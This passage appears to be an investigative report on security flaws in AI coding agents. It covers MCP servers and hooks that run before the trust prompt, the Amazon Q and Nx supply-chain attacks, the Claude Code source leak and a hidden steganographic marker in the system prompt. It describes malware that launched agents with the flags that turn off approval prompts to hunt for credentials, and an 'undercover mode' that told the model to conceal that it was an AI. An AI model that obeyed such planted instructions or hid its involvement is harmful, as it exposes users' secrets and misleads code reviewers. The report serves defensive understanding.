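The vendors' argument is hardest to apply in headless mode. Anthropic's `claude-code-action` program runs Claude Code in GitHub's automated builds, for instance when someone submits a pull request. The trust prompt doesn't appear there because the build has no terminal to show it in. According to Adversa AI, the program also turns on the project's MCP servers automatically, so a project doesn't need a settings file to approve them.

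Adversa AI tested this on its own repository. Within seconds of the build starting, an MCP server from the project sent the build machine's environment variables, including a secret the researchers had planted, to an address they controlled. Real build machines often hold the keys a company uses to publish its software or manage its cloud services. On many public projects, anyone can submit a pull request.

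If accepting the trust prompt makes a project's configuration legitimate, a run without the prompt lacks that step. The best reply is that whoever set up the automated build consented earlier, when they decided what it would process. That is reasonable when the build handles only code that colleagues have reviewed. It is much less convincing for a stranger's pull request, which can change the project's configuration after the person who set up the build last looked at it.

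Adversa AI advises against running Claude Code headlessly on untrusted pull requests. If a team needs automated runs, it recommends limiting them to branches whose changes someone has already reviewed, and keeping cloud credentials and publishing keys off the machine. It also suggests having a person review any pull request that changes `.mcp.json` before the agent runs.

Anthropic has since extended the trust requirement to the helper commands that some projects define to supply login details for an MCP server. According to its changelog, since 20 August 2026 Claude Code runs these commands only if someone has accepted the folder's trust prompt, including in headless mode.

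### Why separate approval for hooks is not enough

OpenAI went further than Anthropic in restricting hooks by adding a second decision to Codex after the trust prompt. Codex 0.122.0 stopped loading hooks from projects that the user had not trusted. From version 0.129.0, Codex also computed a fingerprint of each hook's definition and skipped the hook until the user had reviewed it. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at start-up. If the definition later changes, the fingerprint no longer matches and Codex requires another review. Managed hooks are exempt.

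This is close to what Adversa AI wants for MCP servers, and Datadog Security Labs calls it a useful control. It has two gaps, though. The fingerprint covers the hook's definition but not any script the hook may call, so an attacker could change the script without changing the definition. And the review applies only to hooks. When the Datadog researchers put an MCP server in a project's Codex configuration instead, Codex started it right after the user trusted the project, before the hook review could have any effect.

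The researchers obtained a similar result in Claude Code with an environment setting. When Claude Code starts, it runs Git, the program that tracks changes to code, to learn about the project. A project's settings could influence where Claude Code looked for Git, and so make it run a program from the repository instead. In both tools, this worked without the model responding or the user approving a shell command.

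A vendor could block projects from setting the riskiest environment variables, but Datadog Security Labs expects any such list to remain incomplete because each program can interpret a variable in its own way. Searching a project for hooks before opening it is also incomplete. The researchers publish a broader search that also covers MCP servers, editor tasks and environment settings, but they caution that a project can pass it and still be unsafe. They recommend opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment with no sensitive credentials.

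### Settings that a project can no longer choose

Anthropic defended the trust prompt as the boundary, but it also reduced what a project can do once the user has accepted the prompt. On 27 August 2026 it added a `--restricted` flag, which makes Claude Code ignore user, project and local settings files. The flag also removes the built-in tools that run commands, unless the user asks for them by name, and limits the file tools to the current folder. People can then use the agent to inspect an unfamiliar repository without its author's settings. A day later, Anthropic stopped shared project files from changing the folders where Claude Code keeps its configuration and temporary files.

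The most important change concerned `bypassPermissions`. Until then, a project file could enable this mode unless the user refused at the red warning. That safeguard had already failed once, according to Adversa AI, which lists a March 2026 flaw (CVE-2026-33068) in which a project file that set the mode caused Claude Code to skip the trust prompt. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.53.

Version 2.1.257, which Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.252 to v2.1.258 Key Updates* (2026) dates to 1 September 2026, stopped projects from turning on `bypassPermissions`. According to Anthropic's *settings reference*, the setting now has no effect in either the shared or the local project file, so an attacker cannot get around the rule by supplying the local file. The session starts in Manual mode instead. Users can still select `bypassPermissions` with a flag or in their own user settings, and administrators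 can deploy it through managed settings.

Claude Code already treated `auto` mode in much the same way. For sessions that start in a terminal, a project can still choose among the remaining modes, including `acceptEdits`, which lets the agent change files in the project without asking.

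## Permissive flags in two supply-chain attacks: Amazon Q and Nx, 2025

A project's files can no longer put Claude Code into `bypassPermissions` mode, but a flag still can. Any program running under the user's account can start the agent with that flag, even though flags seem safer because users type them. In the summer of 2025, attackers tampered with two popular programming tools, planting code meant to start coding agents on other people's machines. Both were supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the victims already trust, as someone did with the compression tool XZ in 2024.

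### The tampered release of Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), available as a VS Code extension and a command-line agent. In July 2025, AWS released a version of the extension, 1.84.0, that contained code from an outsider. According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the code included a prompt instructing an agent to wipe the user's computer and delete cloud resources.

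AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the tampering to an access token with too many permissions. The extension's source code was in a public GitHub repository, and an AWS service called CodeBuild automatically built proposed changes. In a companion bulletin, AWS (2025) explains that the attacker used one of these builds to copy the repository's access token from the build machine's memory. The token gave write access to the repository, and AWS's release process automatically included the attacker's code.

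AWS has not said when 1.84.0 was available or how many people installed it. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) puts the release on 17 July, and AWS had published a clean version by 23 July, so the tampered version was the newest for at most six days. BeyondMachines' *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code Compromised* reports more than 950,000 installations of the extension, but that figure is not specific to 1.84.0.

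No damage has been confirmed, and AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from changing any customer's systems. AWS describes the code as "unsuccessful in executing", but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) records that it ran when the extension started and that the error only blocked its call to the command-line agent. *CodeBreach*, by the security company Wiz, also says the code ran on users' machines. On that account, a mistake in the attacker's code protected customers, rather than any safeguard in the editor or the agent. The CVE record gives the flaw a medium severity of 5.1, although the person claiming responsibility told 404 Media that the same access could have done much more damage.

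AWS was slow to tell customers this. In the first version of its bulletin, on 23 July, AWS wrote that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change and that end users were unaffected, which gave readers little reason to check for copies of version 1.84.0. Two days later it acknowledged that the code had gone out with the extension and told customers to remove every copy of that version. McLaughlin, a journalist at The Information, wrote that AWS failed the test if the hacker had wanted to see whether Amazon would own up.

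AWS replaced the stolen credentials, withdrew the release and made it harder to read tokens from the memory of its build machines. But that protection missed a process, which Wiz found in August 2025 and used to take over the repository of another AWS product, a widely used JavaScript library. Wiz had got in through a faulty filter for trusted contributors. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) confirms that four repositories had this fault. AWS extended the memory protection in September and found no sign that anyone else had exploited the filter.

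### The stolen Nx credentials

Nx is a tool for building and testing software. Programmers install it from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025) reproduces the advisory that the Nx team published on GitHub, including a detailed timeline.

On 21 August 2025, the Nx team added an automatic check on pull request titles. The check had a flaw that let outsiders run commands. Someone pointed this out on social media that night. The team noticed the post the next day and removed the check within half an hour, but older branches of the repository still contained it. The team believes that an attacker used one of those branches on 24 August to obtain the token Nx used to publish its packages.

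The attacker published the first malicious version at 6:32 pm US Eastern time on 26 August. A user reported it two hours later, and npm removed the main packages at 10:44 pm. Strumpflohner's Nx post-mortem, *S1ngularity*, gives the exposure as four hours, which is right for the main packages. But the advisory lists two smaller packages that stayed available until 6:20 the next morning, nearly twelve hours after publication.

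Strumpflohner puts Nx's normal use at about 6 million installations a week, and *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) gives 4.6 million downloads. Neither figure measures how many people installed a malicious version. Some victims did not use Nx in their projects but had Nx Console, a VS Code extension that installed the latest Nx package in the background to check its version number. For about four hours, opening the editor with this extension was enough to run the malware.

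The malware collected credentials and published them in a new public repository on the victim's own GitHub account. It also changed the scripts that run when a terminal opens so that they would try to shut down the machine. Attackers later used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public.

The Nx team has not published a count of victims. Two security companies examined the leaked data, in Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* and GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025). Their estimates come from different samples:

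| Estimate | Wiz | GitGuardian |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Victims with leaked secrets | Over 1,700 users | 1,079 systems |
| Distinct secrets leaked at first | Over 2,000 | 2,349 |
| Private repositories made public later | Over 6,700 | 10,767 |
| Victims with a command-line AI tool | About 50% | 33% |
| Success of the malware's use of AI tools | Under a quarter of cases | 95 of 366 systems |

GitHub soon took down the repositories with the leaked credentials, but Wiz found that almost 90% of the GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours later.

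Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an attack on an unnamed client of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. An employee opened a code editor with Nx Console installed, and the malware stole a GitHub token. Within 72 hours, intruders had full administrator rights in the company's AWS account. They copied files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's internal code public. The attack began with Nx, but it also depended on other failures, including an automated deployment role with far too many permissions.

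The Nx team stopped using stored npm tokens and switched to a system that ties each release to its own build process. A person must now approve each release with a second login factor. The team must also approve automated runs on any outside contribution, and Nx Console no longer installs the latest package to check its version.

These protections did not cover every Nx repository. Hsu reports in *Postmortem* that in May 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of Nx Console itself, which stayed on one marketplace for about 36 minutes. Any core contributor could still release the extension alone, and malware had stolen one contributor's credentials a week earlier. That theft began in a project with a setting that should have blocked packages less than seven days old, but the project's package installer was too old to support the setting and ignored it without warning.

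### How the Nx malware used coding agents

Gooding and colleagues call the Nx attack one of the first documented supply-chain attacks to abuse command-line AI tools. According to Wiz, the malware checked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent in headless mode with approval prompts turned off and told it to list files that might be sensitive. The malware could then upload those files along with the credentials it had collected directly.

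The flags in the Nx attack were `--dangerously-skip-permissions` for Claude Code, `--yolo` for Gemini CLI and `--trust-all-tools` for Amazon Q. All three worked as designed, so the attacker did not need a vulnerability in any of them. Anthropic documents the first in its public reference. AWS's bulletins on the Amazon Q incident do not mention which options the planted code would have used, so the clear evidence about flags comes from Nx.

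Approval prompts offer no protection if another program starts the agent, because that program also chooses the options. Someone who had read every prompt carefully and never used a permissive flag could still have an agent running in the background without prompts. Users in these attacks had made no decision about the agent, whereas in the TrustFall dispute Anthropic could at least point to a user who had pressed Enter.

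Wiz found that on some machines the malware failed to run Claude Code with the flag because Claude Code required approval first. This was probably a warning that appears until someone accepts it. If so, it gave some protection, but only to people who had not accepted it before the attack.

### Whether malware needs an agent

One could object that the agent's settings matter little, because malware running as the user can already open every file the user can, and the agent adds no further access. On this view, the victim's security failed when the malicious package ran.

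Most of the evidence from Nx supports this. The malware took environment variables and GitHub and npm tokens without an agent's help. Wiz counted over 2,000 verified secrets in the whole leak, but fewer than 100 valid ones in the roughly 20,000 files from the agents' searches. Many attempts to use an agent failed early. About half the victims had no suitable tool, and others had one with expired credentials or no credit. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received. In many other cases the agent searched only Nx's own folder, and the malware uploaded the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

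The theft that led to the 2026 Nx Console attack also suggests that malware can steal credentials quickly without a coding agent. The malware found and used the contributor's GitHub token within 74 seconds, and Hsu describes no use of a coding agent in the theft.

The argument for taking the agent seriously is that it gives attackers flexibility, since they can describe what to look for instead of programming in every place it might be. Wiz also thinks the method's novelty may help malware avoid detection, although the method is less reliable because it depends on extra conditions. Security software that would flag an unknown program searching a home folder may be less likely to flag a coding agent, which routinely searches files.

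A few stolen secrets can also do great harm, as a single token did to Mandiant's client. It is unclear whether an agent helped find that token. In its main account, Google says only that the malware tried to search with the AI tool on the machine, but in its timeline of the attack, it says AI helped identify files of interest. The malware could collect GitHub tokens directly, so the intruders might well have succeeded without the agent.

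GitGuardian calls the models' refusals an unintentional but valuable security control. However, they are hard to rely on. The attacker rewrote the request several times in a few hours, and Wiz found that the wording affected how often models refused. These results are also for agents from mid-2025, and a more capable agent might be better at searching, recognising a malicious request, or both.

Malware can also benefit from a coding agent without starting it. Gen Digital, a security company, reported in September 2026 that common password-stealing programs now collect the files that agents leave on a machine, which can include login tokens, credentials for MCP servers and past conversations. Turning off a permission mode would not protect these files.

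The objection is therefore largely right about the harm done in 2025. Removing the flags would have prevented only a small part of the Nx leak. But most users would have lost very little, and the change would have closed a route that let an attacker's program run an agent without permission prompts.

### Forbidding a mode without removing it

A company rule against running agents without approval prompts applies to employees, but malware running under an employee's account can still use the flag that turns the prompts off. So can an old script written before the rule existed. Some agents let administrators disable this mode, which blocks the flag no matter who or what uses it.

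Limits on what an agent can access worked better than approval prompts. Gemini CLI restricted itself to its working folders by default, and Wiz found that this restriction blocked almost a quarter of the malware's attempts to use Gemini CLI, even though `--yolo` had turned off the prompts.

A flag passed this way may not appear in any settings file, so a configuration review could miss it. A record of which program started the agent, and with which options, is more useful evidence. Google advises companies to monitor AI tools as closely as the command-line tools their administrators use, and to check agent logs for unusual searches, such as listing sensitive files across a whole machine. Asking employees would not be enough, because victims of the Nx malware could truthfully say they had never turned the prompts off.

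## What the Claude Code source leak of March 2026 revealed

Anthropic's public manual lists the flag that the Nx malware used to turn off Claude Code's approval prompts. On 31 March 2026, outsiders were able to look for options missing from the manual, because Anthropic had published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm with an extra file from which anyone could rebuild about 512,000 lines of source code. Readers soon found dozens of unreleased features, along with working options that the help text left out. They had much more trouble telling which of these an ordinary user could run.

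### How the code got out

Software companies usually scramble closed source code before publishing a program, so that outsiders can run it but not easily read it. A source map is a debugging file that links the scrambled code back to the original. The source map in version 2.1.88 was 59.8 MB and contained the full text of about 1,900 files. According to VentureBeat, Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain company Solayer Labs, had announced the discovery on X by 4:23 am US Eastern time, with a link to a copy.

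*VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) traces the leak to a packaging mistake in which the build produced a source map and no rule kept it out of the package. Xie also blames a known bug in Bun, the tool that builds Claude Code. The blog AkitaOnRails (2026) disputes the second cause, because that bug affects a web development server that Claude Code doesn't use. Either way, the fault was in how the program was built and packaged, not in its own code. Ordinary security tools were not designed to catch this, because they look for coding errors, stored passwords and unsafe dependencies and don't check what ends up in the finished package. Xie wrote a scanner that does, and it blocked a replica of the faulty release. However, Xie built all eight test projects, so the result is weak evidence of how well the scanner would work on real software.

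Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), and said it had exposed no customer data or credentials. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, who suspected that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this. An early version of Claude Code had leaked in a similar way in February 2025.

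Anthropic withdrew the affected version from npm and sent takedown notices to GitHub, but people had already copied the code there more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*. *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* (Engineer's Codex) found that the notices removed direct copies but not a rewrite called Claw Code. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) reports that about 100,000 GitHub users bookmarked the rewrite within days.

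### What readers found

Claude Fast's *Claude Code Source Code Leak* counts 44 feature flags in the code, whereas *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline*, a chapter-length study, counts 89. One feature can have several flags, so we can't tell from either count how many features Anthropic was working on. Axios cites an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that dozens of flags covered features that seemed complete but hadn't shipped.

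One of these features, which Anthropic calls KAIROS, would keep Claude Code running continuously in the background. According to Engineer's Codex, the program would prompt the model every few seconds to check whether anything was worth doing. The model could then fix errors, update files or run tasks without a user request. *Claude Code's Hidden Features*, one reader's guide to the source code, adds that the agent would keep daily logs and could send the user notifications.

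An agent that starts its own tasks while the user is away would have to rely mostly on permissions someone had granted in advance, as in headless mode. The user would have to find out afterwards what the agent had decided to do, and the logs would be important evidence.

Readers also found an "undercover mode" for Anthropic employees who use Claude Code on public projects. InfoQ (2026) reports that it instructed the model not to mention internal codenames, unreleased version numbers, internal Slack channels or that it was an AI. Most of this protects company secrets, but Xie objects that hiding the AI's involvement prevents reviewers from telling which files an AI wrote and might need closer inspection. This mainly concerns projects that received code from Anthropic's staff. VentureBeat expects other companies to want something similar for their own public work.

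Some options worked but were missing from the help text. *Claude Code's Hidden Features* lists about a dozen, including `--advisor`, which adds a second model to review the first one's work, and `--remote`, which creates a session on Anthropic's servers. In a comment beside `--remote`, a programmer wrote that it should stay "undocumented until GA" (general availability, or full release). Anthropic has since documented `--advisor`, `--teleport`, `--channels` and `--remote-control`, and Claude Code still accepts `--remote` as an old name for `--cloud`.

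This suggests that Anthropic often left options out of the manual because they were unfinished. That reason is common and fairly innocent, but an option that works before its release can affect a company's code as much as a documented one.

Guides to the leaked source are not always reliable. *Claude Code's Hidden Features* describes `--teleport` as sending local work to a remote session, but according to Anthropic's manual it does the reverse, resuming a cloud session in the user's own terminal. *Undocumented Internal Flags* also describes it as a way to resume a session, so the first guide's description is probably a misreading of the code.

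Other findings were less worrying than they sounded. *The Claude Code Source Leak* (Kim, 2026) drew attention to a function that searches users' messages for signs of frustration. Kim later told Scientific American that the result doesn't change how the model responds and only helps Anthropic measure how often users get frustrated.

### Code that exists and code that can run

A feature in the leaked source may be absent from the program people install. When Anthropic builds Claude Code, the build tool replaces each build-time feature flag with "true" or "false", then deletes any code that can no longer run. *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* explains that public builds therefore contain no code that depends on the KAIROS flag. The source map preserved the files as they were before this deletion, so readers saw features that their own copies lacked and that no command or setting could turn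 on.

Code that remains in the build may still be off until a feature flag from Anthropic's servers turns it on, but other code works without such a flag. According to *Claude Code's Hidden Features*, the command `/heapdump`, which saves a copy of the program's memory to the desktop, was available in every build but hidden from users.

| State of the code | Who can turn it on | Example |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
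| Removed from the public build | Nobody using that build | KAIROS |
| In the build, waiting for a remote switch | Anthropic | The `/advisor` command |
| In the build and ready to use | Any user who knows the name | `/heapdump` |

An administrator can ignore removed code until the next update, but a feature behind a remote switch can appear without an update. If any user can turn the code on, the administrator needs to make a decision about it immediately.

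Many features depend on more than one condition. Voice input had a build-time flag, required an Anthropic login and could be turned off remotely in an emergency. A background process that reorganises the agent's memory also had a remote switch, but the user's own setting overrode it. Coordinator mode, in which one agent directs several others, had an environment variable that seemed to let anyone turn it on. But the mode also had a build-time flag, so the variable would do nothing in a build that didn't include the mode's code.

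Even with the source code, it is easy to be wrong about who can use a feature. *Claude Code's Hidden Features* lists `--afk` among the older names that still worked for the auto mode option, but *Undocumented Internal Flags* marks it as available only to Anthropic staff. The best way to settle such a disagreement is to run the public program, but a failed attempt may show only that Anthropic hasn't turned on the feature for that account.

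### Following auto mode through the gates

The help text of the leaked build left out `--enable-auto-mode`. This option enabled auto mode, in which a second model checks actions instead of the user. Anthropic had just announced the mode as a research preview, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* told developers to use the option. Someone who came across it in the source could easily have mistaken it for a secret way around approval prompts.

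Auto mode, like KAIROS, had a build-time flag. Because Anthropic was already offering the mode to customers, it must have left the code in public builds. So a build-time flag doesn't show that Anthropic had removed a feature from those builds. Readers also found a remote setting that could make auto mode available by default, limit it to users who asked for it, or hide it completely.

Access also depended on the user's account. Anthropic offered the auto mode preview first to Team plan customers and planned to extend it to Enterprise and API customers within days. Administrators could block auto mode in managed settings. A user who met all these conditions still had to start Claude Code with the option and then press Shift+Tab to select auto mode.

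Anthropic's announcement described who could use auto mode more accurately than the help text, which would have led an auditor to conclude that nobody could, or the source code, which might have suggested that everybody could. An auditor would still have needed to check the account and the managed settings on each machine.

In version 2.1.111, Anthropic removed the `--enable-auto-mode` option and added auto mode to the Shift+Tab choices by default. A company that searched its start-up scripts for the option would then have found nothing, even though the mode had become easier to reach. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that sessions on most paid plans would soon start in auto mode.

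Watching the program run can also mislead people. The first edition of *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) took its list of Shift+Tab choices from a recorded session. A later check against version 2.1.246 showed that the list was wrong. Three modes are always available, and two more appear only when they have been enabled. A recording shows what one person could select on one machine, and other users may have different choices.

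### Whether the leak helped attackers or defenders

VentureBeat argued that the leak let attackers study how Claude Code handles hooks and MCP servers, and design a malicious repository that would run commands before the user saw a trust prompt. Paz was more concerned about Anthropic's internal systems, since a skilled attacker might use details about them to get around safeguards. According to Xie, the leaked files included details of this sort, namely the addresses of internal databases, though an address alone doesn't let anyone log in.

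Even before the leak, secrecy had not protected Claude Code very well. Check Point's researchers had found the 2025 MCP flaw with the help of Anthropic's public documentation, and Axios notes that outside developers had reverse-engineered Claude Code. Some of its competitors publish their source on purpose. Barbaste and colleagues list OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe as openly developed agents, though Google has since announced a closed-source successor to Gemini CLI.

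Within a day, criminals were using news of the leak to spread malware. *Weaponizing Trust Signals*, by the security company Trend Micro, describes fake GitHub repositories that offered the leaked source, some of them near the top of Google's search results. The downloads installed a password stealer and a program that routed other people's internet traffic through the victim's computer. Trend Micro found 104 repositories with related names created within a week of the leak, and confirmed that two distributed malware. It thinks the same group had been running similar schemes since February under the names of more than 25 other products. These attacks relied on interest in the leak rather than on the code itself, so they are not evidence that the source helped anyone break into Claude Code.

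The leak is easy to confuse with a separate attack on the same day, which did not involve the leaked source map. Someone had published malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript package. VentureBeat warned that anyone who installed or updated Claude Code through npm during a period of about three hours might have received one of them.

The leak let defenders compare Anthropic's documentation with the code. It also made Claude Code easier for researchers to study. An earlier study of thirteen coding agents had excluded it because Anthropic doesn't publish the source, but Barbaste and colleagues used the leaked copy to compare its permission controls with those of ten other agents.

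That copy soon went out of date. When Barbaste and colleagues finished their study in July 2026, the March snapshot was still their newest source, although Claude Code had reached version 2.1.206. They warn that the current program may differ from what they describe. Suspicions about hidden functions also continued after the leak. CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* reports that a Chinese regulator issued a warning that July about an undisclosed marker.

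The leaked code is going out of date, which is a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. An attacker can use an old copy as long as one of its weaknesses remains in the current version, but an auditor needs to know everything the current version can do. Anthropic's takedown notices may also have discouraged companies from using the leaked source in their own security reviews, while criminals had less reason to care about them. The leak probably helped both sides a little at first, then increasingly favoured attackers as the code aged. Publishing the source regularly, as with Codex, gives defenders a current copy to examine, though they would still need to know which features the vendor had switched on remotely.

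## The undisclosed marker in Claude Code's system prompt, 2026

On 2 April 2026, two days after the source leak, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code with a function that its release notes didn't mention. Under certain conditions, the function made barely visible changes to the system prompt, the instructions and background information that the harness sends to the model with each request. The changes recorded whether the user's computer was set to a Chinese time zone and whether its requests went to an address that suggested a reseller or a Chinese AI lab.

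*Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) is a detailed analysis of the marker, published on 30 June. Thereallo, a web developer who uses that name online, had been checking version 2.1.196 of Claude Code for privacy problems. Belanger (2026), in the Ars Technica report *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance*, credits Thereallo with the discovery, but The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits a Reddit user called LegitMichel777. Anthropic soon confirmed that the function existed and said it was removing it.

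### What the marker recorded

Claude Code gives the model the date in a sentence such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." The function could replace the apostrophe with a character that looks almost the same, and the hyphens with slashes. This is steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

The function acted only when `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the variable involved in the API-key flaw, held an address other than Anthropic's own. Claude Code then checked the computer's time zone and compared the address with two lists. In *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, Schmalbach (2026) counted 147 entries in the list of domains, including those of large Chinese companies and of services that appeared to resell Claude. The other list had eleven keywords that pointed to Chinese AI companies, such as "deepseek" and "minimax".

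| What Claude Code found | Change to the date sentence |
| :-- | :-- |
| Time zone set to Shanghai or Urumqi | Slashes instead of hyphens |
| Address on the domain list | A curly apostrophe |
| Address containing a keyword | A second lookalike character |
| Address matching both lists | A third lookalike character |

Four possible apostrophes and two date formats give eight combinations, so the marker could encode the answers to three yes-or-no questions. That is far too little information to identify a person, or even the company whose address had matched. But a request that reaches Anthropic also comes from an account. If a reseller had forwarded the request, the account would be the reseller's, and Anthropic presumably wanted to find such accounts.

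The first entry in the domain list, "cn", matched every address under China's national domain. A company outside China whose gateway matched neither list would have sent the usual sentence, even though Claude Code had run the check.

### When it began and when it ended

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, described the function on X as "an experiment we launched in March". The Decoder dates the function to version 2.1.91, released on 2 April. Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* puts that release around 3 April. It treats the March date as unconfirmed because no source had quoted Anthropic giving it, but The Decoder quotes Shihipar's statement.

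The code supports April as the date the function reached users. Schmalbach compared successive releases and found an ordinary date sentence in 2.1.90 and the new function in 2.1.91. The function was still there in 2.1.92 and in 2.1.196, the release that Thereallo examined. Shihipar's "March" probably refers to earlier work inside Anthropic.

It is less clear which release removed the marker. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that China's National Vulnerability Database listed versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 as affected, which would make 2.1.197 the first version without it. Agentpedia also names 2.1.197 and says it came out early on 1 July.

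Other records give earlier dates for 2.1.197. Anthropic's release page gives 30 June, and Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.197* (2026) gives the evening of 29 June, before Thereallo's article appeared. Shihipar said that the team had already merged the change and that it "should be fully rolled back in tomorrow's release". *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码* (屠, 2026), a Chinese news report, dates that release to 1 July. This fits 2.1.198 better, since Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026) dates that version to the same morning. An auditor examining old sessions should therefore treat it as uncertain whether 2.1.197 still contains the marker.

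The release notes don't settle the question. Anthropic's *v2.1.197* announces only a new model, Claude Sonnet 5. Tech Dev Notes doesn't mention the marker in its summary of 2.1.198 either, though this is a third-party summary, not Anthropic's own list. The notes for 2.1.91 and 2.1.197 don't mention that Anthropic had added the function or was removing it.

### Why readers of the leaked source could not have found it

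The leaked source code was from version 2.1.88, three releases before the marker appeared. People had read that version closely, and y-agent's *Transparency & Trust*, for example, reports extracting 403 pieces of prompt text from it. But version 2.1.90 still had the ordinary date sentence, so the leaked code almost certainly didn't contain the marker.

An auditor who examined all of version 2.1.88 could have correctly reported that it contained no such marker, but the report would have been out of date two days later. To keep up, auditors have to compare each new release with the previous one.

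An audit's findings also depend on what the auditor compares. *cchistory* (Zechner, 2025) is a tool for tracking changes to Claude Code's system prompt between versions. Comparing prompts can reveal new instructions, but prompts recorded on an ordinary machine would have shown the same date sentence before and after 2 April. Schmalbach found the change by comparing the code that produced the sentence.

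That takes more work because Anthropic's build process gives functions meaningless names that change from release to release, so many differences between two versions are only changes of name. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), Claude Code has run as a native program, built separately for each operating system, since version 2.1.113 on 17 April. By 2.1.196, the main npm package was only a small wrapper, so Schmalbach had to look for the function inside the Linux version.

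### Why ordinary review missed it

Most people never change the address Claude Code sends its requests to. The function exited immediately on their machines, so a tester could watch a normal installation for weeks and see nothing unusual.

Even a tester who did change the address would probably have missed the marker. Recording Claude Code's traffic with a local program, as Check Point's researchers had done, would have triggered the check. But that program's local address matched neither list, so the sentence would have stayed the same unless the computer was set to a Chinese time zone. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) advises worried developers to capture full requests in a test environment and look for odd characters. This is sensible, but it works only if the test meets the conditions that produce those characters.

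Anthropic had encoded both lists, so searching the program for a word like "deepseek" would not have found the list of keywords either. Thereallo easily reversed the weak encoding, but a person first had to notice the encoded text and think to decode it.

Even if a company's gateway had recorded a marked request, an administrator reading the log would have seen a correct sentence about the date. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* points out that some editors and logging systems convert unusual punctuation to the standard kind, which would have erased part of the evidence. A privacy reviewer would normally examine telemetry, where data has named fields, rather than the punctuation of a prompt.

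Penligent, a security company, lists as an open question whether turning off telemetry also turned off the marker. The code that Thereallo published checks only the API address before it continues, which suggests that the telemetry setting did not affect the marker.

### What reverse engineering could show

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from the finished product, without its maker's help. Thereallo found the function in an installed copy of Claude Code, rewrote the scrambled code in readable form and decoded the lists. This showed what the function examined, when it ran and what it changed.

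According to Agentpedia, the security researcher Adnane Khan confirmed the behaviour in versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196. Schmalbach reproduced the function's output for several sample addresses and got the expected changes. He also found that the function didn't look up the user's internet address or check for a VPN, a service people often use to hide their location. Some online commenters had missed these limits.

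Thereallo's copy had Anthropic's digital signature, so it came from Anthropic. The signature didn't prove that Anthropic meant to include every line, because a company can unknowingly release tampered code, as AWS did with Amazon Q. Shihipar's statement confirmed that Anthropic had included the marker intentionally.

Reading the program could not show what happened after a request left the user's machine. Schmalbach had not captured live traffic, and noted that a custom gateway receives the marked prompt first and might not forward it to Anthropic. If someone used Claude Code with a DeepSeek model, for example, the marker could have gone only to DeepSeek.

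Penligent considers it reasonable to infer that Anthropic's servers read the marker, though nobody outside the company has seen the server code or logs. Shihipar's account makes this more likely, because a marker cannot detect resellers unless it is read. It is still unclear how long Anthropic kept the information, how many accounts it marked, and whether it blocked or investigated anyone as a result. 屠 observes that Anthropic did not dispute the technical findings but did not explain why it had kept the function secret. Malwarebytes noted that Anthropic had published no detailed account by 7 July.

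### Anthropic's reason and the objection about consent

Shihipar said the experiment was meant to prevent "account abuse from unauthorized resellers" and to protect against distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Distillation is common and not illegal, as Belanger points out, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers from querying Claude on a huge scale to improve a rival model.

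Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* explains that AI labs get around this through services that resell access. Agentpedia reports Anthropic's estimate that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax carried out more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Washington Post, which Belanger cites, found resellers offering subscriptions that normally cost $100 a month for as little as $12.

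Secrecy had a practical purpose, because a reseller could have deleted openly labelled information before passing the request on. A hidden marker works until someone finds it, which took almost three months in this case. Thereallo argues that any serious opponent could easily have evaded it. That is probably true of a large AI lab, but a careless reseller might never have looked for it.

The argument is weaker for the later part of those three months. Shihipar said the team had since introduced stronger protections and had "been meaning to take this down for a while". So for some of that time, Anthropic left an undisclosed function on people's computers that, by its own account, it no longer needed.

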